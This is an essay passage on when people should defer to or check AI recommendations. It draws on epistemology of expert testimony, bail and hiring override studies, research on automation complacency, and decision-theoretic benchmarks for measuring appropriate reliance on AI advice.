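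Raz's argument for deference as a policy is based on track records, and it applies equally well to the doctor. Suppose the doctor weighs the system's answer against a personal impression and therefore gives way in 16 of the 20 disagreements. If the doctor has no special ability to tell which 16, the system will be right in 12 of them and the doctor will be right in one of the remaining four. Adding the 75 patients whom both diagnose correctly makes 88 correct diagnoses, compared with 90 if the doctor gives way every time. Partial deference brings only part of the benefit because, each time the doctor holds out, the system is more likely to be right.

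The argument holds only if overriding the AI is no better than guesswork, and it applies to choices between fixed answers. When the answer is a quantity, averaging the AI's estimate with a person's can be more accurate than using either alone. If a model's sales forecasts are typically off by 8 units and a manager's by 10, and the errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by about 6.4. Dawes and colleagues report that Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, who studied business forecasts, recommended "50% model and 50% manager". The managers in Blattberg and Hoch's study also had information that the models lacked.

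Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless. If an authority's word has replaced all my own reasons, I have no basis for recognising that the authority has said something outrageous. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence that we weigh with everything else we know. If the diagnostic system returns "eczema" for a photograph that shows only the patient's sleeve, the doctor should obviously reject the answer, and a theory of deference has to explain what entitles the doctor to do so.

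In a 2020 paper, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann try to supply the explanation without giving up preemption. They argue that learning what a better judge believes defeats my own reasons on the question, much as learning that a thermometer is unreliable defeats my reading of it. My grounds for thinking someone is a better judge are separate, and I may keep examining them. On this account, the doctor must not conclude from a vague impression of the rash that it is fungal, but may conclude from the photograph of a sleeve that the system has not seen the rash.

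The two sides often lead to the same decision. A doctor who weighs all the evidence correctly, and has only a hunch to set against odds of three to one, will side with the system in every such case, as a doctor following preemption would. The decisions can differ when the doctor has a fact whose strength is known and which the system's record does not already reflect, such as the tenfold ring. Weighing the evidence then gives the better answer, and a strict ban on using one's own reasons would exclude it. The remaining case for preemption is practical, that people who allow themselves to weigh the evidence will think they see broken-leg cases far too often. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Lange, who has applied this debate to AI, still prefers a view on which the user's own reasons keep some weight.

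### Overrides in courts and hiring

The best field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overrode it. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to evaluate their decisions by that risk alone.

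A judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if free. Older parole research had the same gap. It followed only released prisoners, so critics suggested that it might have missed the interviewers' best decisions. Dawes and colleagues dismissed this as speculation without data. Angelova and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing outcomes for judges' decisions. Courts assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix, but some judges released many more people than others. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and extended the trend to estimate what would have happened if everyone in that group had gone free. Repeating this for many cut-off scores let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example,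 they compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with a hypothetical algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores, so neither could do better just by being stricter.

When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done better by flipping a coin to decide whom to override. These results depend on extrapolating trends beyond the observed data, but they held up under several extrapolation methods and definitions of misconduct.

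The successful judges were no more experienced than the others, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in their use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. To identify the successful judges, a court would have had to check their results, as Meehl proposed, because neither override rates nor experience distinguished them.

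Evidence from hiring also supports deference. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. If these managers were the best judges of talent, their hires should have been better. The evidence from medicine is less clear. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they are better informed.

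A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favours the judge over the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in which the judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve the decisions. The paper also estimated that the system, deciding alone, would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have committed a new crime if released. It found no clear difference in how often the system and the judge released people who did go on to offend.

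This does not quite show that the algorithm was less accurate overall. The judge was clearly preferable only if one case of needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. But the algorithm did not prove better at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The two bail studies may not conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison kept the cut-off set by the system's designers, which made the system stricter than the judge. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge does and still recommend requiring bail from too many of them. That would be a reason to move the cut-off, but it would give little support to overriding the algorithm case by case. Ben-Michael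 and colleagues also describe only one judge, deciding with and without the recommendation, who may well belong to the skilled minority. The Wisconsin result does rule out a general presumption that deferring to a widely used scoring tool gives better decisions. Someone has to establish that the tool is better at the job in question than the person who would otherwise decide.

### When a few named exceptions do best

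Glotz's friend scored 90 by always following the rule, 86 by making every exception that seemed reasonable, and 92 by making an exception only for broken legs. A short list of permitted exceptions can therefore beat both full deference and full discretion, but only under certain conditions.

The exception has to be a fact that the checker can name before the case comes up, and that two checkers would recognize in the same way. "The defendant is dead" qualifies, and so does "the photograph does not show the rash." "Something about this one feels off" does not, because it has no limit. The fact must also be missing from what the system uses, or else the checker counts it twice, and it must be strong enough to outweigh the system's lead. (If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, more than half of the overrides must be right. The exact threshold shifts with the harms, and a rare catastrophe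 may justify an exception that loses on the average score.)

Checkers also have to keep to the list of exceptions. Bishop and Trout advise going straight back to the rule after an exception, since every departure makes the next one easier. If a hospital finds that its doctors stretch an exception for photographs that don't show the rash to cover any photograph that could be better, it may get fewer mistakes by allowing no exceptions. But a judge with a long, audited record of successful overrides should have more discretion than the list gives. Angelova and colleagues similarly conclude that no single oversight policy suits checkers of such different ability.

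Someone must also keep the accuracy figures up to date. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use unaltered for decades after they have become outdated. Evidence that a rule outperformed doctors in one decade is therefore not enough reason to defer to it in the next. When a system is applied to a new kind of patient and the stakes are high, Bishop and Trout recommend first testing it against experts on those patients. If no test is possible, they would still favor the system, provided it has outperformed experts in a range of similar settings. The doctor's judgment is also untested on the new patients and only seems more adaptable.

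Dawes and colleagues would rather have experts improve the formula than overrule it. A clinician who believes that a sign matters should record it for every patient, so that a statistician can find out how much it matters and add it to the model. The model can also include a human judgment, such as "this patient seems evasive", if the clinician makes that judgment for every patient. Recht is wary of this approach because turning each decision into something a machine can score leaves out benefits that doctors and judges consider but nobody records, and because the person a decision affects cares more about that decision than about the average.

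On accuracy alone, whether the doctor was right to defer on the steroid prescription depends on what the clinic knew about rings. If past cases had established the tenfold figure and the clinic had listed the ring as an exception, a doctor who saw it and deferred anyway broke a good rule. If nobody had checked the figure against past cases, the doctor had reason to defer, because the system had been right in three out of four disagreements and the strength of the ring as evidence was unknown.

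## The case that the label rests on a faulty standard

The doctor's record over a hundred patients shows how well a rule of deferring works. But whether the doctor should have gone down the corridor to use the microscope depends on what a sensible person with a full waiting room would have done. Critics of the bias label argue that researchers often skip this question and instead compare people with an imaginary observer who examines everything and misses nothing, then call the shortfall a bias.

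### Shortcuts and their settings

This complaint predates the debate about AI. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began cataloguing how people's judgments depart from logic and probability theory. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects that when judgments and theory disagreed, Tversky and Kahneman always blamed the mind rather than the theory. Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, admits he is a party to this dispute. But Leonard Savage, who laid much of the theory's foundation, thought it applied only to "small worlds", where a person knows every possible outcome in advance.

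Gigerenzer's alternative builds on Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors. On this view, called ecological rationality, judging a way of making decisions requires knowing the environment in which people use it. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to heuristics, strategies that ignore some of the available information to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately. It holds that a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the setting, and that no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself.

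They illustrate this with an experiment by Karl Duncker, who asked people to mount a candle on a wall using only matches and a box of thumbtacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but many people missed it because they thought of the box only as a container. The same habit helps someone who needs to tighten a screw, because they can pick up a screwdriver without trying every tool in the toolbox.

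Accepting an AI's answer without looking further is also a heuristic. According to Hertwig and colleagues, how well a simple strategy works depends partly on how much weight each clue deserves. If the best clue outweighs all the others combined, a person who uses only that clue will make the same decisions as one who weighs everything. In the rash example, the system's answer doesn't always outweigh the other clues, because a ring that is ten times as common with fungus can overturn odds of three to one. Deferring without a close look at the skin therefore works well in a clinic that almost never sees such rings, but less well in one that often does.

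Simon also objected that the standard theory ignores the time and effort that deciding takes. People rarely have the time or information to list every outcome and work out its probability, so he proposed that they look for a decision that is good enough and takes a reasonable amount of effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage also saw that the theory, taken literally, requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

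The same entry separates the standard for evaluating an answer from advice on how to reach one. The axioms of arithmetic define correct sums, but nobody would teach them to a child who adds badly. Similarly, a skin scraping can show that a doctor's diagnosis was wrong without showing that the doctor should have taken one. An experimenter who planted errors knows which answers are wrong, but needs a further argument to show how hard participants should have looked for the errors.

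### Missing a signal and failing to look

In a 2000 paper, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument about people who monitor machines, and Moray returned to it in 2003. The paper was about complacency, the aviation term for a lack of vigilance that comes from wrongly assuming all is well. Researchers had usually inferred complacency from the failures that operators missed. Moray and Inagaki replied that even an operator who divides attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some failures.

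Suppose a guard can look at only one of 20 screens each second, each fault shows for ten seconds, and faults are equally likely on every screen. A guard who checks the screens in order sees each one every 20 seconds and misses almost half the faults. No other order would catch more. To show that the guard was complacent, an investigator would have to show that the guard looked less often than this or neglected some screens.

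SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a reference page on aviation safety, adds that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence the observer needs before acting. An operator who looks often enough can still fail to recognize a faint signal.

Moray and Inagaki also thought the label unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that it blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". Gigerenzer has a similar suspicion about talk of bias in general. After the 2008 financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article suggesting 17 cognitive biases as causes. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own illegal conduct and irresponsible lending. This shows why an organisation might prefer to blame biases, though it doesn't show that the biases were imaginary.

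Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered the critique in a 2010 review by including its standard in their definition. They defined complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate, with a visible effect on performance. Under this definition, Moray's argument counts against inferring complacency from missed signals alone, but not against the concept, though researchers still have to work out the optimal rate.

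In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson do this for a flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Participants kept an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks between set levels, and watched four engine gauges. The automation usually corrected abnormal gauge readings. When it didn't, participants had ten seconds to notice and correct the problem themselves.

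To find the best way of dividing attention, Bagheri and Jamieson first had a few people look at one display at a fixed pace, timed by a metronome, and measured how badly they did at each pace. From the results they drew a curve for each task, running from 1 (complete failure) for someone who never looks to 0 (perfect performance) for someone who looks all the time. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel tanks, and let *G*, *A* and *T* be the three curves. If each look takes a second, the best strategy is the one that minimises

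*G*(*x*) + *A*(*y*) + *T*(*z*), with *x* + *y* + *z* no greater than 1.

The solution was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same whether the automation corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block or only 9. The malfunctions it did not correct came without warning, so catching a given share of them took about the same number of looks no matter how few there were.

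Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to eye-tracking records of 24 people from their earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was constantly reliable looked at the gauges less often than was optimal, and less often than the other participants. But falling short of the optimum does not by itself show poor monitoring. Participants sometimes had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard, so nobody could have reached the optimum, and three of the four groups fell significantly short of it overall.

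The comparison with the other participants is stronger evidence. They did the same three tasks, looked at the gauges more often and caught more of the failures. They also did about as well on the aircraft and fuel tasks, though the experiment was too small to be sure. People with reliable automation could therefore have monitored the gauges better without doing much worse, if at all, on their other tasks. So researchers can meet Moray's demand for a standard, and part of the charge holds in this experiment.

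But other details of the same experiment support Moray. The reliable group's monitoring got worse over the first three blocks, then improved until it was comparable to the other groups' by the eighth. If trust in reliable automation had made these people complacent, their monitoring should have kept getting worse. Even after their monitoring improved, they still caught a smaller share of the failures, so a researcher who counted only missed failures would still have called them complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency is a poor explanation of what happened.

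Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that the task gave people little reason to keep looking. Someone following the optimal strategy would look at the gauges about 140 times in each block and find only two failures if the automation was reliable, or seven if it was not. They also doubt that the gauges needed automating, since a person looking that often could have caught nearly every malfunction unaided. Moray and Inagaki had this kind of design fault in mind.

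The optimal rate of looking at the gauges also depends on the measure of harm. Bagheri and Jamieson scored the share of failures missed, so missing both failures in a reliable block counted as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. This fits their instruction that the tasks were equally important. But if every missed failure did the same harm, the optimal rate for people with reliable automation would be lower than the model's, and the group's behaviour would seem more sensible.

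### When a second look pays

The calculation is simpler for a checker who receives one AI answer at a time and must decide whether to check it. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. A check corrects a share *s* of these errors but overturns a share *f* of the correct answers. Let *L* be the harm from a wrong answer, whether the AI or the checker introduced it, and let *c* be the burden of a check, in the same units as *L*.

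A person who accepts the answer unchecked has an expected loss of *e* × *L*. A person who checks has three possible sources of loss, namely the errors that get through, the correct answers that the check spoils, and the check itself. The expected total is

*e* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *c*.

Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*e* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *c*.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, and checking its answers corrects half of its errors but overturns 1 percent of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 mistakes. Checking corrects 100 of them but introduces 98 new ones, a net reduction of two. If each check takes three minutes, the checkers spend 500 hours to achieve this, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does more harm than losing 250 hours of work.

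Even a check that takes no time or effort can make things worse. With *c* set to zero, the rule becomes *s*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. For an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time, the right-hand side is 49, so a check reduces mistakes only if it is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The check in the example barely passes, at 50 times. A better check that caught 90 percent of the errors and spoiled only one correct answer in a thousand would reduce mistakes by about 170 in 10,000 cases.

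When checks are slow, *c* can be the main consideration. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank might have done better to have someone prepare them by hand.

Checkers don't have to treat every answer alike, since *e* may be much higher for some than for others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they found was to let the AI decide the confident cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. If an AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, making less effort when it is confident, which an observer might call automation bias, saves work where a check is least likely to help.

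The doctor in the rash example could also have chosen which answers to check. Suppose that examining a scraping takes ten minutes, catches 80 percent of the system's errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers. The system makes ten errors per hundred patients, five among the 20 patients on whom it and the doctor disagree and five among the other 80. Testing only those 20 would catch four errors and wrongly overturn an average of 0.75 correct answers, so each net error prevented would take about an hour. Testing the other 80 would also catch four errors but would wrongly overturn 3.75 correct answers, so each net error prevented would take about 53 hours.

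The doctor leaned towards fungus before the system returned "eczema", so this patient was one of the 20. On these figures, the doctor should have used the microscope if a wrong treatment does more harm than an extra hour's delay in the waiting room, as many doctors would think it does. The check was more worthwhile than the system's overall accuracy of 90 percent suggested, because the system is right only 75 percent of the time when it disagrees with the doctor. Under this rule, then, failing to check is sometimes a mistake and sometimes justified.

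In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposes that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and instead ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, someone who fails to see a risk has set *e* too low. Someone who accepts it may have estimated *e* correctly but care less about the harm, or more about the time and effort of checking, than the investigator does.

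Aerossurance applies her approach to an incident near Doncaster in 2015, when track workers had a near miss while walking back from their work site on a line open to trains. They had made the same walk earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again after lunch. But one uneventful walk is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of meeting a train had been one in 20, the first walk would have passed without incident 19 times out of 20. The workers seem to have misjudged the risk, and the burden of taking precautions does not excuse that misjudgment.

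Gigerenzer would probably be wary of the checking rule because it treats bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints, which he says distorts Simon's idea. Doctors also rarely know *e*, *s* and *f* for a given patient, and finding them out also takes time. Moray's argument has the same problem. SKYbrary's page describes critics who think complacency is impossible to prove because nobody can define the optimal rate of looking, but in that case nobody can show that the operator looked often enough either.

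However, one can often criticise someone's checking without knowing the optimum. In the flight simulation, other people monitored the gauges better without doing noticeably worse on other tasks, which was enough to justify criticism. Rough figures can also settle some cases. If an AI is wrong about 2 percent of the time and a check is only ten times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, the check does more harm than good even if it takes no time or effort.

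### Evidence already in view

A person can be excused for not looking for more evidence when doing so would take too much time or effort, but this does not excuse ignoring evidence they have already seen. The physicians who kept trusting a worthless AI classification after watching 60 patients' outcomes had no further test to run. Interpreting evidence can still take effort or training, as with the heatmaps that some clinicians may not have known how to read, but that excuse applies in far fewer cases than a shortage of time.

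A defender of heuristics could reply that ignoring evidence sometimes improves decisions. Hertwig and colleagues report that simple strategies are more likely to match or beat complex ones as uncertainty grows. Glotz's friend, for example, would have predicted better by ignoring how tired Glotz looked. But this defense requires some reason to think that people who use the clue decide less accurately than people who ignore it. A full waiting room is not such a reason. It may excuse a doctor who never gets to the microscope, but not one who sees the ring, knows what it means and prescribes the steroid anyway.

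## Which benchmark separates good reliance from bad

In most experiments on AI advice, participants see a case and the AI's answer, then give their own answer without the option of a further test. To say that participants followed the AI too often, researchers need a benchmark, or standard of correct behaviour. They call behaviour that meets the standard appropriate reliance, but they use at least three different standards. After-the-fact scoring requires people to follow the AI when it turns out to be right and reject it when it doesn't. Matching requires them to follow it about as often as it is right. The rational-agent benchmark requires them to do what an ideal reasoner with the same information would do before knowing the outcome.

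An invented example shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. A person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 80 right and the person, working alone, gets 70. Their errors are independent, so both are right on 56 questions (0.8 × 0.7 × 100), only the AI is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. Apart from their disagreement on 38 questions, the person has no sign of when the AI is wrong. Always following the AI gains the person 24 right answers and loses 14, for a total of 80. Nobody can expect to do better with this information, because the AI has a 63 percent chance of being right in any given disagreement (24 out of 38).

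### Scoring each case afterwards

After-the-fact scoring traditionally counts every wrong answer accepted from the AI as over-reliance and every right answer rejected as under-reliance. By that count, the person who always follows the AI over-relies 20 times, but on six of those questions they would have been wrong anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that leaves such cases out. Participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers they correct when the AI offers the right one. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers they keep when the AI offers a wrong one. Full deference scores 24 out of 24 on the first and 0 out of 14 on the second, so it still produces 14 over-reliance errors even though it is the best policy available.

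Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow an AI that is better on average if its errors are random and nobody can detect them. They designed their measure for tasks where many errors follow a pattern, and they describe a perfect score as a theoretical goal. But they define reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. In the example, this would take more than 80 right answers, so no possible behaviour counts as appropriate.

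*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that people can't use an after-the-fact standard to make decisions, because they don't yet know the outcome. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose the wrong doctor. The standard can also classify identical decisions differently. Suppose an AI predicts that neither of two borrowers with identical loan applications will default, but one does. By this standard, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on one and over-relied on the other.

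A perfect reliance score does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 percent of the time, but gives explanations that reveal exactly when it is right. Avery, who is 80 percent accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50 percent accurate alone, both follow it only when it is right. Their reliance is equally good, but Avery classifies 82 percent of the images correctly and Blake only 55 percent.

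After-the-fact counts can even suggest the wrong remedy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, cite experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers sorted the mistakes, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less. The same contradiction appears in the 80/70 example if the person follows the AI on a random share of questions and answers the rest alone. The table gives the expected results, with errors counted by Schemmer and colleagues' method.

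| Questions on which the person follows the AI | Right answers | Over-reliance errors | Under-reliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 24 |
| A random 50% | 75 | 7 | 12 |
| A random 80% | 78 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| All | 80 | 14 | 0 |

At 80 percent, over-reliance errors outnumber under-reliance errors by more than two to one, but the person would improve by relying on the AI more. A researcher who recorded only over-reliance would give the best rating to the person who ignores the AI, even though that person has the lowest score. This matters in practice because all 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 used some form of after-the-fact scoring, and 13 specifically measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance.

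### Matching reliance to accuracy

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely accepted norm that if an AI is accurate 80 percent of the time, an expert should rely on it in about 80 percent of cases. The norm is attractive because a perfect checker reviewing 100 of the AI's answers would accept the 80 right ones and reject the 20 wrong ones.

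A person who accepts the right number of an AI's answers may still accept the wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts seven of its answers can get anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the questions right, depending on which three they reject. Accepting as many answers as the AI gets right is necessary for a perfect score but does not ensure one.

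For people who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, matching does harm. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *r* the share of its answers that a person accepts. Rejecting an answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the opposite one, so if the person chooses at random which to reject, the expected accuracy is

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*).

If the AI is right more than half the time, expected accuracy rises steadily with *r*, the share of its recommendations accepted, so the best policy is to accept them all. Someone who instead matches *r* to the AI's accuracy makes the same mistake as the forecaster who tried to pick out the 30 reoffenders among 100 identical parolees. With an AI that is 70 percent accurate, they would be right 58 percent of the time instead of 70.

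Matching lowers the score less in the 80/70 example because the person's own answers contain some information. Following the AI on a random 80 percent of questions gives 78 right answers, two fewer than full deference. The person still agrees with the AI on about 92 questions, since the two often reach the same answer independently. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a larger share of the AI's answers than are right, so 92 still counts as over-reliance. To agree on only 80, the person would have to overrule the AI in 20 of the 38 disagreements. If they chose those 20 at random, their expected score would fall to about 75.

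Matching is more useful for detecting neglect of an AI, because it requires only totals. Suppose a clinic knows that its AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and finds that its doctors accepted only 50 of the answers. The clinic can tell from these totals that at most 20 of the 50 overrides were correct, so the doctors rejected at least 30 right answers and got at most 70 questions right. If the doctors had accepted all 100 answers, the clinic would know that they had accepted 20 wrong ones, but not whether the doctors could have spotted any of them.

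### What a rational agent would have done

Fok and Weld prefer a standard that they call strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. Guo and colleagues turned this idea into something that researchers can calculate. (Signal detection theory leads to a related benchmark for yes-or-no decisions.)

They treat the person's unaided answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. Cases of agreement don't count, because there is nothing to choose. Researchers also specify a payoff for each outcome, which lets them count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm. The framework then compares four scores:

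1. The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the score of an ideal reasoner who knows how well the person and the AI do on average but can't look at individual cases. This reasoner always follows whichever of the two is better.
2. The rational benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideal reasoner who also sees each case and both recommendations, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff.
3. The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the score of an ideal reasoner who must choose the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases for doing so.
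4. The last score, *B*, is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the person and the ideal reasoner then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = *R* − *R*ₘ

discrimination loss = *R*ₘ − *B*

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R*₀, the most that seeing the individual cases could add. In the 80/70 example this difference is zero, because the ideal reasoner can do no better than always follow the AI. We can't divide by zero, so the losses here are in right answers per hundred questions. Someone who always follows the AI has neither loss. Someone who follows it on a random 80 percent of questions has a reliance loss of two and no discrimination loss, because nobody could have told the cases apart.

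Now suppose that ten of the 38 disagreements involve blurred photographs, and that the person is right on eight of those ten. On the other 28, the AI is right 22 times and the person 6 times. The overall scores are still 80 for the AI and 70 for the person, but an ideal reasoner would override the AI on the blurred photographs and get 86 right (56 + 22 + 8). A person who always follows the AI still gets 80, and the whole shortfall of six is reliance loss. A person who overrides the AI on ten disagreements picked at random gets about 77. This person follows the AI at the ideal rate, so the whole shortfall of about nine is discrimination loss.

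The random overrider can still gain from changing how often they follow the AI. If they can't learn to recognise blurred photographs, they should stop overriding, which would raise their score from 77 to 80. The ideal rate is best only for someone who can tell which photographs are blurred. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice, steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

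The blurred photographs also show why accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful an AI is as an adviser. The AI's and the person's individual scores are the same in both versions of the example, but the best combined score is 80 in one and 86 in the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's output on its own from its value when combined with what the person knows, and argues that the combined value is usually what matters for advice. A related earlier paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), looks for information in the person's decisions that the AI has not used, and vice versa.

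### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Lai and Tan had found that people did better and followed the AI more when it gave them more information. In the reanalysis, always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition. Even an ideal reasoner who followed the AI only as often as the participants did would have done worse than always following it. The participants' own judgment added so little that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

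Gagan Bansal and colleagues had made the comparison fairer by using an AI about as accurate as the participants at multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the advice didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance, since they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have addressed the main problem.

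In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others made their own first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right rate of reliance without helping them recognise when the AI was likely to be wrong.

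These results depend on estimating how well an ideal reasoner could have done, which is hard. It requires knowing how often the AI is right in cases that look just like the present one, but when the cases are pieces of text, almost no two are alike. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate assumes that the details of each case made its outcome certain, which in effect gives the ideal reasoner hindsight. In the original 80/70 example, it would put the rational benchmark at 94, because at least one of the person and the AI is right on 94 questions, and full deference would again fall short by 14. The lower estimate groups similar cases and uses the success rates within each group.

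The main results use the upper estimate, so they may exaggerate how badly people distinguished good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues report that the lower estimate supports the same conclusions. The hotel review finding is the most secure, because even a reasoner with hindsight did only slightly better than one who always followed the AI.

The framework also assumes that the final decision must be one of the two recommendations, so it does not yet cover a manager who averages their own sales forecast with a model's.

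### What the ideal reasoner is allowed to know

Under a rational-agent benchmark, the same behaviour can count as good or bad reliance depending on what information the ideal reasoner has. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. If the reasoner knows only the past records of the human and the AI, the best policy is to follow the better performer every time, which can never beat that performer. A reasoner who also sees the case can judge when to depart from that policy, as a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The reasoner can also use the AI's answer to decide what to check. If the AI rarely gives false positives, the reasoner can accept a "yes" and scrutinise only a "no".

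The ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' framework also knows how often the AI is right in the experiment, which participants often do not. Schemmer and colleagues' test of their own measure shows how much this matters. They asked 199 people to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake with the help of an AI that was 86 percent accurate in general, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on eight of them. Participants who received no explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before they saw the AI's advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 29.6 percent of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues call a severe share of under-reliance.

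An ideal reasoner who knew that the AI was right on only half of these reviews, but not which half, would ignore it completely. By that standard, the participants followed the AI too much. A reasoner who knew only the 86 percent figure would have followed it every time, so by that standard they followed it too little. The researchers gave participants no figure. To judge fairly whether people were biased, we should compare them with a reasoner who knows only what they had been told or could have worked out. A hospital deciding whether to keep a system should use the true accuracy, whatever its doctors believed.

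### The defence of after-the-fact scoring

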